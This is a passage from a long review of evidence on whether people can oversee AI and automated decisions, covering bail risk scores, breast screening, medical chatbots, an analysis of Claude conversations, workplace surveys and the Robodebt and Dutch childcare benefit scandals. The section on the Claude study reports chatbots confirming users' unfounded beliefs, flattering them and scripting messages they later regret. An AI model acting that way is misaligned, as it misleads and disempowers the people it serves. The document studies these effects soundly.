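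In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more when the AI explained its answer. Explanations had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. Neither of the newer findings proves cause and effect, because the experiments that divided up the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A system can also help by being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, each improvement of 0.1 raised the accuracy of the person and AI together by about two percentage points, relative to whichever was more accurate alone. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was equally confident whether it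 was right or wrong, so users could not use its confidence to tell when it was wrong.

### Can reviewers correct unfair recommendations?

Green argues that policies requiring people to oversee algorithms have two flaws. First, people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they often reject good advice and follow bad advice. Second, the policies make a faulty system look safe enough to buy, and when it goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved its output. He also mentions a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores the risk to children.

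Wilson and colleagues tested whether people would correct racial bias in AI hiring recommendations. They gave 528 people four hiring scenarios each, with four minutes per scenario to choose three of five applicants to interview. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often. When a simulated system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

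The applicants were about equally qualified, so following the system never meant choosing someone worse. That probably made participants more compliant than they would have been if a strong applicant had lost out to a weak one. But in practice, too, a reviewer may have no reason to object to any single recommendation, because the unfairness is visible only across many of them. First taking a test of their unconscious associations between race and status made participants 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

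Professionals with money at stake were much less obedient, but they did not remove the bias either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust, chose one person from each pair, and earned more if that person had done well. Some participants had advice from a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told participants which version they had and warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

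Participants followed the two versions equally often. Even when the software rated one person clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. They favoured women without AI, treated men and women about equally with the fair version, and favoured men with the generic version. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias. The fair version made the treatment of men and women more equal than the warning about the generic version did, but it did not reduce bias over nationality.

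In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether they had been right.

Recruiters in another study did make AI's choices fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored shortlists on how equally they treated men and women, with higher scores for fairer lists. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the shortlists recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Shortlists from recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations scored 0.813. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched by hand made the fairest choices. They could find candidates the system had overlooked, which a reviewer who can only approve or reject names cannot do.

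### Risk scores in front of judges

Court studies offer better evidence than simulated hiring because they involve real judges and defendants. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and analysed it in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At each of 1,891 bail hearings, the judge either released the defendant on a promise to return or required cash bail. In about half of the hearings, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime.

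The PSA is much simpler than a chatbot. It adds up nine factors, such as age and earlier convictions, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge also had information the PSA left out, such as the defendant's ties to the community and sometimes a prosecutor's account of the arrest.

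A judge's mistakes are hard to count because nobody knows how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. Researchers can still compare her mistakes with and without the score by randomly choosing the cases in which she sees it. Suppose that in each group of 100 defendants, the same unknown number, N, would behave well if released without bail. Without the score, the judge releases 70, of whom 60 behave well and 10 don't. She has made 10 mistakes by releasing people and N − 60 by demanding bail from people who didn't need it, a total of N − 50. With the score, she releases 72, of whom 61 behave well and 11 don't. Her total is 11 + (N − 61), which is also N − 50. The score therefore made no difference to the number of mistakes, even though the researchers don't know what that number is.

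The real trial had a similar result. Seeing the PSA did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions. The judge followed its recommendations slightly more often, with disagreement falling from about 30% of cases to 25%. Following the PSA alone would have led to worse decisions, mainly because more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. A large language model that the researchers tested in place of the judge also did worse. The human check worked in the sense that the judge was right not to follow the PSA more closely.

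*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. Overruling a tool can also do harm. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often detained people the tool had recommended releasing, and that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

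Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. This is good evidence that judges don't automatically defer to software, but weaker evidence about modern AI, because nearly all the tools were simple statistical formulas. The review found only one court or parole system using advanced machine learning, Pennsylvania's parole board. The tools are also not very accurate. Given one defendant who will go on to offend or miss court and one who won't, typical pretrial tools give the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time. A judge who ignores such a tool might respond differently to one that was right far more often and gave fluent reasons.

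Researchers have since run another randomised trial of the PSA in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to design a score based on the likely outcome of each decision the judge could make, instead of only the defendant's risk. That is closer to what a judge needs to know, since a high-risk defendant may do no better after a week in jail.

### Breast screening and medical chatbots

The best evidence that oversight can work comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the radiologist Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an image-analysis system called Transpara. Transpara scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

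Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with the AI system Transpara found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms rose only slightly, from 1.4% to 1.5%, and radiologists had 44% fewer images to read. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. The number of cancers found between screenings is a more useful measure, because it includes those that radiologists missed. In *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not cause radiologists to miss more cancers.

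A radiologist still looked at every image in the AI group. The workload fell because low-risk images had one reader instead of two, and this did not require radiologists to read faster. The result therefore doesn't support letting Transpara clear low-risk women by itself, or giving each radiologist twice as many images per hour.

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have to check its advice themselves, and they do it less well. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Oxford in which 1,298 UK adults were given medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and whether to see a doctor or go to hospital. Those given a chatbot did no better than those who used a search engine or any other method they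 would normally use.

According to the trial's paper in *Nature Medicine*, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but people using the same models did so less than 35% of the time. Participants often didn't know which symptoms to mention and struggled to tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones, whereas a doctor would have known what to ask and which answers to discount.

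Companies have since replaced all three models, and a newer chatbot that asked better questions could remove much of the problem. The participants were also acting out someone else's symptoms, which may have made it harder for them to notice an important detail. Still, the trial gives reason not to judge a chatbot by its exam results. It also bears on Perlman's argument about people who have no professional to turn to. For them, a chatbot should be compared with a search engine, and in this trial it was no better.

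### Why some reviewers did better

What people could add to the system's answer seems to matter more than whether they could overrule it. They could overrule it in nearly all of these trials, so that can't explain why some results were good and others bad. The Wisconsin judge heard things that the PSA did not take into account, and the people who identified birds were already better at it than the AI. The participants who chose between equally good job applicants had almost no reason to disagree with the recommendation.

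Having the reviewer do some of the work herself also seems to help. Swedish radiologists read the mammograms, and the recruiters with the fairest shortlists ran their own searches. A person who only approves or rejects an answer can do so without thinking about the case, so an organisation that wants a real check should give her a task she cannot finish without looking at the evidence. In the benefits office, the officer could record what the bank statements show before seeing the software's flag. That would take longer, and an office that bought the software to save time may not accept it.

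Feedback is cheaper, at least where the correct answer is known quickly. Shaw and Nave could tell participants within seconds whether they were right. A radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer, and an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. In such fields, reviewers can discover their mistakes in time to learn from them only if someone deliberately tests them, for example by hiding cases with known answers among the real ones.

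Green would move much of the responsibility from the individual reviewer to the organisation. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case. The trials support Green's main point. Before anyone's benefits depend on a system, an agency can test whether reviewers will catch its errors, and results have varied too much between settings for the agency to assume they will.

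### Better decisions with weaker skills

A trial can show that AI improves decisions without measuring how it affects the people who make them. MASAI compared how many cancers each kind of screening found, but it did not test whether radiologists who had grown used to Transpara could still read mammograms as well without it. That skill would matter if the software failed or began to make a new kind of mistake.

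The best-known measurement of this kind comes from colonoscopy, and Shaw and Nave cite it as evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced image-recognition software to mark possible growths on the live video. Doctors then used the software in only some examinations. The researchers analysed the 1,443 examinations done without AI, before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

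A fall of six percentage points among experienced doctors in only three months would be alarming if the software caused it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients or the workload may have changed as well. During the later period, doctors who had the software switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the rate before the software arrived and suggests that something else did change. Deskilling could still explain part of the fall, since a doctor who had become less attentive might miss growths that the software missed too. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to give the software to some doctors and not others, then test everyone without it at intervals.

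A lasting loss of unaided skill would matter most if it left doctors unable to tell when the software was wrong, because their review would then be a formality.

It is even harder to draw conclusions about trust from these results. Defendants in Dane County did not know whether the judge had seen a score. The comparison of errors required this, since a defendant who knew might have behaved differently. But it meant the trial could not test whether people accept a bail decision less readily when they know that a formula helped to make it.

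## Records of chatbot use and surveys of workplaces

In a trial, researchers decide who uses AI and for what. Records of ordinary use show what people ask for when no researcher has set them a task. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a person "situationally disempowered", which can happen in three ways:

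- Her beliefs become less accurate. A woman suspects that her partner is plotting against her, and the chatbot confirms it without evidence.
- Her value judgements stop being her own. She asks whether he is a bad person and adopts the chatbot's verdict.
- Her actions stop fitting her values. The chatbot writes a message ending the relationship, and she sends it although it doesn't express what she wants.

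Losing a skill or deferring to an adviser is not enough by itself to count in the study. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to live by her own values. The study therefore leaves out much of what the prediction is about, such as a woman who gets excellent advice from Claude and stops ringing her sister.

### How a classifier rated the conversations

Two AI models read the conversations so that no researcher had to see private chats. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category. For beliefs, a case might be mild if the chatbot fails to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion. For actions, "moderate" means that the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions, and "severe"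 means that the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The row for actions is the closest measure of delegation to AI. It has the highest moderate rate and the lowest severe rate, so people seem much more likely to hand over a few important decisions than to let a chatbot run their lives.

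Rates were far higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The 8% includes moderate cases, so it isn't comparable with the 1 in 1,300. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall rates, so the rate for relationships is more relevant to concerns about marriages.

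The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level can greatly distort the rates of rare cases. In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would rate about 76 as severe for beliefs and about 400 as moderate. If just 20 of those 76 were really moderate, more than a quarter of the severe ratings would be wrong. The classifier could also have rated severe conversations as moderate, and the first model discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

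### Why potential is not harm

In Sharma and colleagues' study, a severe rating means that a conversation was of a kind that could mislead someone. The researchers usually couldn't tell whether it had misled the user, because they saw only a single conversation. They explain this "potential" with the example of a doctor who controls which medicines her patient can get and gives him much of what he knows about his illness. She could easily lead him to act against his own interests, even if she never does.

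If Claude told a woman that her partner was abusive, it may have been right, and a good friend might have said the same after hearing only her side. Nobody has rated conversations between friends on this scale, so there is no baseline for judging whether chatbots are worse.

About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. These counts are probably too low, since few people return to the same conversation to report how things went. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But people also regret messages they wrote without help.

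In one pattern, people asked Claude for help with a romance over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude told them what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. The other person was getting to know someone whose messages came largely from Claude. That is displacement for both people, but the study's categories cover only the user. Sharma and colleagues suggest that later research examine how people disempower others through AI.

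Sharma and colleagues consider a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. Even at the low rates they found, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential to distort beliefs, 48,000 to distort value judgements and 17,000 to distort actions. These figures are for conversations, not people, and adding them together would count some conversations more than once because the categories overlap. The estimates also depend on another chatbot's users behaving as Claude's did in one week of December. There are no equivalent figures for benefits, because the researchers did not count conversations that left people better informed or more confident in their own judgement.

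### Ratings and a possible rise

Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. This fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering chatbots.

Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values by following Claude's script or moral verdict. The classifier often identified these cases by the user's regret, so the low ratings are to be expected and don't show that people realize their mistake in time and learn from it. More worryingly, people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

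A company that trained its model directly on such ratings might therefore make the problem worse. Companies often train on a "preference model" instead, which predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts by generating 32 replies to each and selecting those it scored highly. Selecting replies this way did not much change the share that were disempowering, so Anthropic's training may not encourage such replies, but it does little to prevent them.

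The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The first link in the prediction, that capability raises reliance, would produce such a rise, but so could a change in which conversations get rated. Suppose 300 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about faulty code and 30 have moderate or severe potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the share with such potential rises from 3% to 3.75%, although nobody is using the chatbot differently. The share also rose within personal subjects, so a shift in topics cannot explain all of it. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

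Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial reason to find little harm, but two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had reason to expect harm because they had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. Outsiders cannot check the private conversations, but the researchers have published their classifier instructions, which other companies could use on their own records.

### Asking AI instead of a colleague

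Chat records seldom show whom a user would otherwise have asked, but researchers can ask workers this directly in surveys. BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells coaching to employers, surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the US with the Stanford Social Media Lab. Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and three co-authors described the survey in *Harvard Business Review* in October 2026.

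SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents get quick information from AI instead of asking a teammate, and that for 37% AI also replaces routine chats or check-ins with colleagues. Only 20% said they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues.

The 83% matters because not all of the questions are as simple as where to find a form. Smashing Magazine's *The “Bug-Free” Workforce* (2026) points out that a quick question sometimes reveals that two people have misunderstood each other's plans, or turns into a longer discussion that neither expected. An AI system would answer the question but leave the misunderstanding in place.

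People whose colleagues ask AI instead of them may also lose something. Of those surveyed, 49% said teammates come to them less often because the teammates try AI first. A manager at a building materials company told the researcher Zach Mercurio that "no one really asks me anything anymore" because they ask Microsoft's Copilot, and wondered what the point of being there was. The 49% figure is partly guesswork, because people can notice that they get fewer questions but have to infer why.

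*AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that trust and coordination were at least 20% lower where people turned to AI instead of a colleague. Werdmuller describes this as a drop, but the result compares people who use AI in different ways, so it doesn't show that anyone's trust fell.

A much larger survey had a similar result. In 2025, the consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne questioned about 48,000 people in 47 countries. *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* reports that half of the employees surveyed said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. That figure doesn't show how often they do so or whether the collaboration it replaced was useful.

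Employers who worry about their teams may buy coaching from BetterUp, and KPMG advises companies on how to adopt AI. These commercial interests may affect which questions the two firms ask and which answers they publicise, but don't make the figures wrong.

AI's effect on relationships at work also seems to depend on whether people use it for tedious tasks or in place of conversations with colleagues. Smashing Magazine describes another *Harvard Business Review* study, in which people who used AI to get rid of tedious work reported feeling more connected to their peers because they spent more time away from the keyboard.

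### Do people turn to AI because they lack good colleagues?

The surveys would give the same result if people turned to AI because they already distrusted their colleagues or had nobody to ask. Downes (2026), replying to Werdmuller, suggested, "only partly in jest", that the colleagues try being better colleagues. When a manager once proposed that a colleague help Downes with some coding, the answer was "Just use Claude."

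This explanation could account for the whole 20%. Suppose a firm has two departments of 100 people each. In the first, people help each other, everyone rates their trust in colleagues at 80 out of 100, and a quarter usually ask AI first. In the second, everyone is too busy to help, everyone rates their trust at 50, and three-quarters usually ask AI first. AI has not changed anyone's trust, but across the firm, those who ask AI first have an average trust of 57.5, which is 21% lower than the others' average of 72.5.

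Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, found some evidence that distrusting people leads to trusting AI. They asked 55 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each of 30 imaginary situations. These ranged from wanting to know when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%, favouring AI for facts and people for social and moral questions. Students who had earlier reported less trust in people were more likely to choose AI, a pattern the researchers call "deferred trust".

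The study is too small to settle much. All the students were studying psychology or nursing at one university, and none had to act on a choice. Asking about trust first also doesn't prove that the students distrusted people before they used chatbots, since some may have been using chatbots for years and lost some of their trust in people during that time.

Two larger data sets also fit the explanation. SmarterArticles reports that Microsoft, which sells Copilot, surveyed 31,000 workers in 2025 and found that their most common reason for asking AI rather than a colleague was its availability at any hour, cited by 42%. Sharma and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the Claude conversations showing moderate or severe dependence came from people whose human support had collapsed. Most of the others came from people who had some support, but with gaps. A chatbot has not displaced a friend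 for someone with nobody to ask, although it could make her less likely to look for one.

AI use can also lower trust without replacing any conversation. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time when she had not used AI and 24% of the time when she had. Heavy AI users at a real company might trust their teams less because their teams have stopped trusting them.

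These explanations can all be true at once. An employee might ask AI because her colleagues are too busy to help. They then get to know her less well, and she becomes even less inclined to ask them. In that case AI would have made an existing problem worse, and the company would not solve it by removing the software without also giving colleagues time to help.

### One day at Procter & Gamble

Random assignment can rule out the possibility that people chose AI because they distrusted their colleagues. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, used it in an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. (The 2025 working paper counted 776.) Participants spent a working day developing a solution to a real problem in their own business unit, and the best proposals went to its leaders. The researchers assigned them to one of four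 arrangements:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | One professional | One professional and AI |
| In a pair | One researcher and one commercial specialist | The same kind of pair and AI |

People working alone with AI produced work as good as that of pairs without it. AI also supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Without it, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups proposed more balanced solutions when they had AI. AI helped mostly by improving people's initial ideas, and less by helping them pick the best one.

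People who used AI also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than people who worked alone without it. That counts against the idea that working with AI is bound to feel lonely, at least on the first day. The researchers measured excitement, frustration and similar feelings, but they didn't measure whether colleagues trusted each other, and people can enjoy working with a chatbot without getting to know their colleagues any better.

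The result on quality also complicates using the experiment as a reply to the surveys. If one person with AI does as well as two people without it, a manager has less reason to put two people on the job. This harmed nobody in the experiment, but over several years the research staff and commercial staff might hardly meet. A company could still keep its pairs, for example so that new staff learn from experienced ones. McCombs School of Business describes a similar concern in research by Edward Anderson, which found that AI helps teams learn in the short term but can hamper learning across the organisation.

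In a smaller experiment, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked 33 groups of three to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. In 16 of the groups, the third member was an AI system posing as a peer. *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the AI talked more than anyone else and contributed the least new information. The two students in each of these groups responded less to each other and felt a weaker sense of belonging than students in all-human groups.

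At Procter & Gamble, AI was available to people working alone or with a partner, whereas in Irvine it took the place of a third student and joined the conversation. The Irvine experiment also used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and gave the students only about 18 minutes. A more capable model might have done less harm if it stayed quiet at the right times, but more useful contributions might also have drawn the students' attention even further from each other.

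### Combining records, surveys and experiments

It would be unethical to randomly assign people to a chatbot that encourages their belief that the police are stalking them, so records of real use are the only large-scale evidence that such conversations happen, and roughly how often. Records could also help researchers use the experiments on flattery to estimate its effect on society. Cheng and colleagues measured how an approving reply affects someone in a quarrel, but a society-wide estimate would also require knowing how often people in quarrels get such replies, how many of them also talk to a friend, and how long the effect lasts. Records can provide the first of these numbers, but the other two would require following the same people outside the chat.

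Workplace surveys cover colleagues who have known each other for years, unlike one-day experiments with strangers or newly formed pairs. A company could study such colleagues and test whether AI use lowers trust or low trust leads people to use AI by introducing the software in stages. It would measure trust in every team, randomly choose which teams get the software first, and count how often colleagues ask each other for help over the following year. If trust was already low among the people who went on to use AI most, and then changed no more in teams with the software than in teams still waiting for it, low trust in colleagues probably led to the heavy AI use rather than resulting from it.

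Even a good survey of staff would miss much of what matters about an institution. Officers in a benefits office might trust each other and still approve wrongful investigations. Researchers would need to ask people outside the office whether claimants can get those decisions reversed and whether they accept the office's right to make them.

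## Official inquiries into automated decisions, and the legal checks

Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used software to identify supposed overpayments of benefits, and all three wrongly accused huge numbers of people. Courts, parliaments and auditors then investigated and established what the software did, what staff could check and whether claimants could get decisions reversed, which a survey of staff could not have shown.

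None of these systems was highly capable AI. Australia's divided one number by another, Michigan's followed fixed rules, and the Dutch tax office used a fairly simple statistical model to choose which files to check. The cases are good evidence about how offices come to rely on software and how long it takes to make them stop, but weaker evidence about what would happen with more capable software.

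### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

In Australia, welfare payments depend on what people earn each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government looked for overpayments by comparing reported income with tax records, which often showed only what an employer had paid someone over a year. If the person didn't supply fortnightly figures, the government spread the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their income. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

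An invented example with a simplified benefit rule shows how this created debts. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. In January she stops work to study and starts receiving a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above that.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
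|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit she could claim on the averaged income | – | A$50 |

The tax record of A$26,000 is correct, and so is everything she told the benefits agency. But the averaged figure makes it look as though she was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, so the government demands A$5,850 that she doesn't owe. Until early 2017 it could also add an automatic 10% fee, for a total of A$6,435.

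Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. Among benefit recipients with any income, he found that the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from less than 3% for youth payments to between 5% and 10% for parenting payments, as Austaxpolicy reports. Averaging could also make a debt too small. According to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, the department running the scheme never modelled how often averaging made debts too large or too small (Glenn, 2017, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*).

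### What Australian staff could check

Before 2015, a compliance officer who suspected an overpayment asked the person for payslips. If the person sent none, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and could average the annual figure only after trying everything else. This process was slow, and officers investigated about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches that turned up each year.

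From July 2015, staff stopped asking employers about people's income. When people didn't reply, or replied incompletely, officers averaged their income by hand, in a first stage that covered 100,000 cases. The government was therefore using the faulty method before it automated the calculation. An online system took over most of this work in 2016, and the department expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in a year. Automation let it apply the method to about 39 times as many cases a year as officers had once investigated. The royal commission wrote that the automated system involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*).

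Automation can harm more people even if the error rate stays the same, because it allows more reviews. Glenn reports that about 20% of people who explained a mismatch turned out to have no debt, about the same share as under the manual process. At that rate, 20,000 reviews would burden 4,000 people who owed nothing, and 783,000 would burden about 157,000. Many people had to find payslips up to six years old, though the tax office told those with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years.

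People could ask for a reassessment, but a person didn't always look at their evidence. One woman who had worked casually for three employers told the Ombudsman that she requested a reassessment online and got a text message at two the next morning confirming the debt. When a specialist finally used her payslips, the debt fell from A$2,203 to A$332. In another case, a compliance officer looked at the evidence but wrongly decided that the claimant had worked for the whole year, leaving in place a debt of A$5,875 that later fell to zero.

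### Why it took more than four years to stop

The royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It also found that the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, includes these findings. The wider package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

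By early 2017 the problems were public. Recipients had complained, and a long-time employee of the benefits agency had spoken to a journalist, according to extracts from the commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia. But that April the Ombudsman reported that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. The royal commission later found that deception involving one of the responsible departments lay behind the Ombudsman's report. The report's reassurance about accuracy is therefore worth little, although its account of how the system worked is still useful.

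The right of appeal helped individuals but did not stop the Robodebt scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that income averaging did not prove a debt, but the government kept using it against other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing such rulings when they raised important points of law, which would let lawyers for other claimants use them.

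Deanna Amato, who had worked for half a year and then studied, brought a test case in the Federal Court, and the government conceded in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Refunds averaged A$1,900 a person, and about 7,000 people were due more than A$7,000, according to Victoria Legal Aid (2020).

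Compensation took much longer. A 2021 settlement provided A$112 million, but almost a third of the people in the class action got nothing from it (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*). The royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

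The second settlement also covers some people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the greatest harm came from a rule about repayment. The tax office, which pays childcare benefit, treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form wrongly or paid too little of the cost themselves, according to NL Times' *Parents faced unprecedented injustice* (2020). It then reclaimed the whole benefit. Suppose a parent received €10,000 towards childcare costing €12,000, but paid the nursery only €1,500 of the €2,000 she owed. It might have been proportionate to reclaim a few hundred euros, but the tax office could demand all €10,000, and it often didn't tell parents why.

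The tax office used software to help choose whom to check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that a model gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see why they had scored so high. They could clear an application, but if they found a mistake, the tax office's reading of the law did not allow them to reclaim only part of the money. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

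By a common estimate, about 26,000 parents were wrongly accused between 2004 and 2019. Some lost their homes, and marriages broke up. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) puts the total at 3,104. Neither figure shows how many of the children would have stayed at home without the benefit debts. But in one family, the tax office demanded €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned, and penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000 before the couple's two daughters went into care.

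The National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of several hundred families in 2017. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for answers. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. Of 722 families who had asked for help over children in care, 23 had their children back by early 2024.

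A second inquiry, by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, examined how the affair could have happened. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024; roughly "blind to people and justice"), blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts. The committee also found that politicians and journalists had pushed for the harsh policy on fraud, so the two professions that exposed the affair had also helped to cause it. It warned that the same patterns were still in place and more scandals could follow.

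The effect on trust is harder to establish than the effect on family finances. The committee's chair, van Nispen (2024), told parliament that some victims' trust in the state could not be restored. This testimony doesn't show how many people lost trust, or whether anyone outside the affected families did. Measuring the loss would have required asking the same claimants about their trust before the accusations began and after the compensation, and there seems to be no such study of any of the three cases.

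### Michigan's MiDAS

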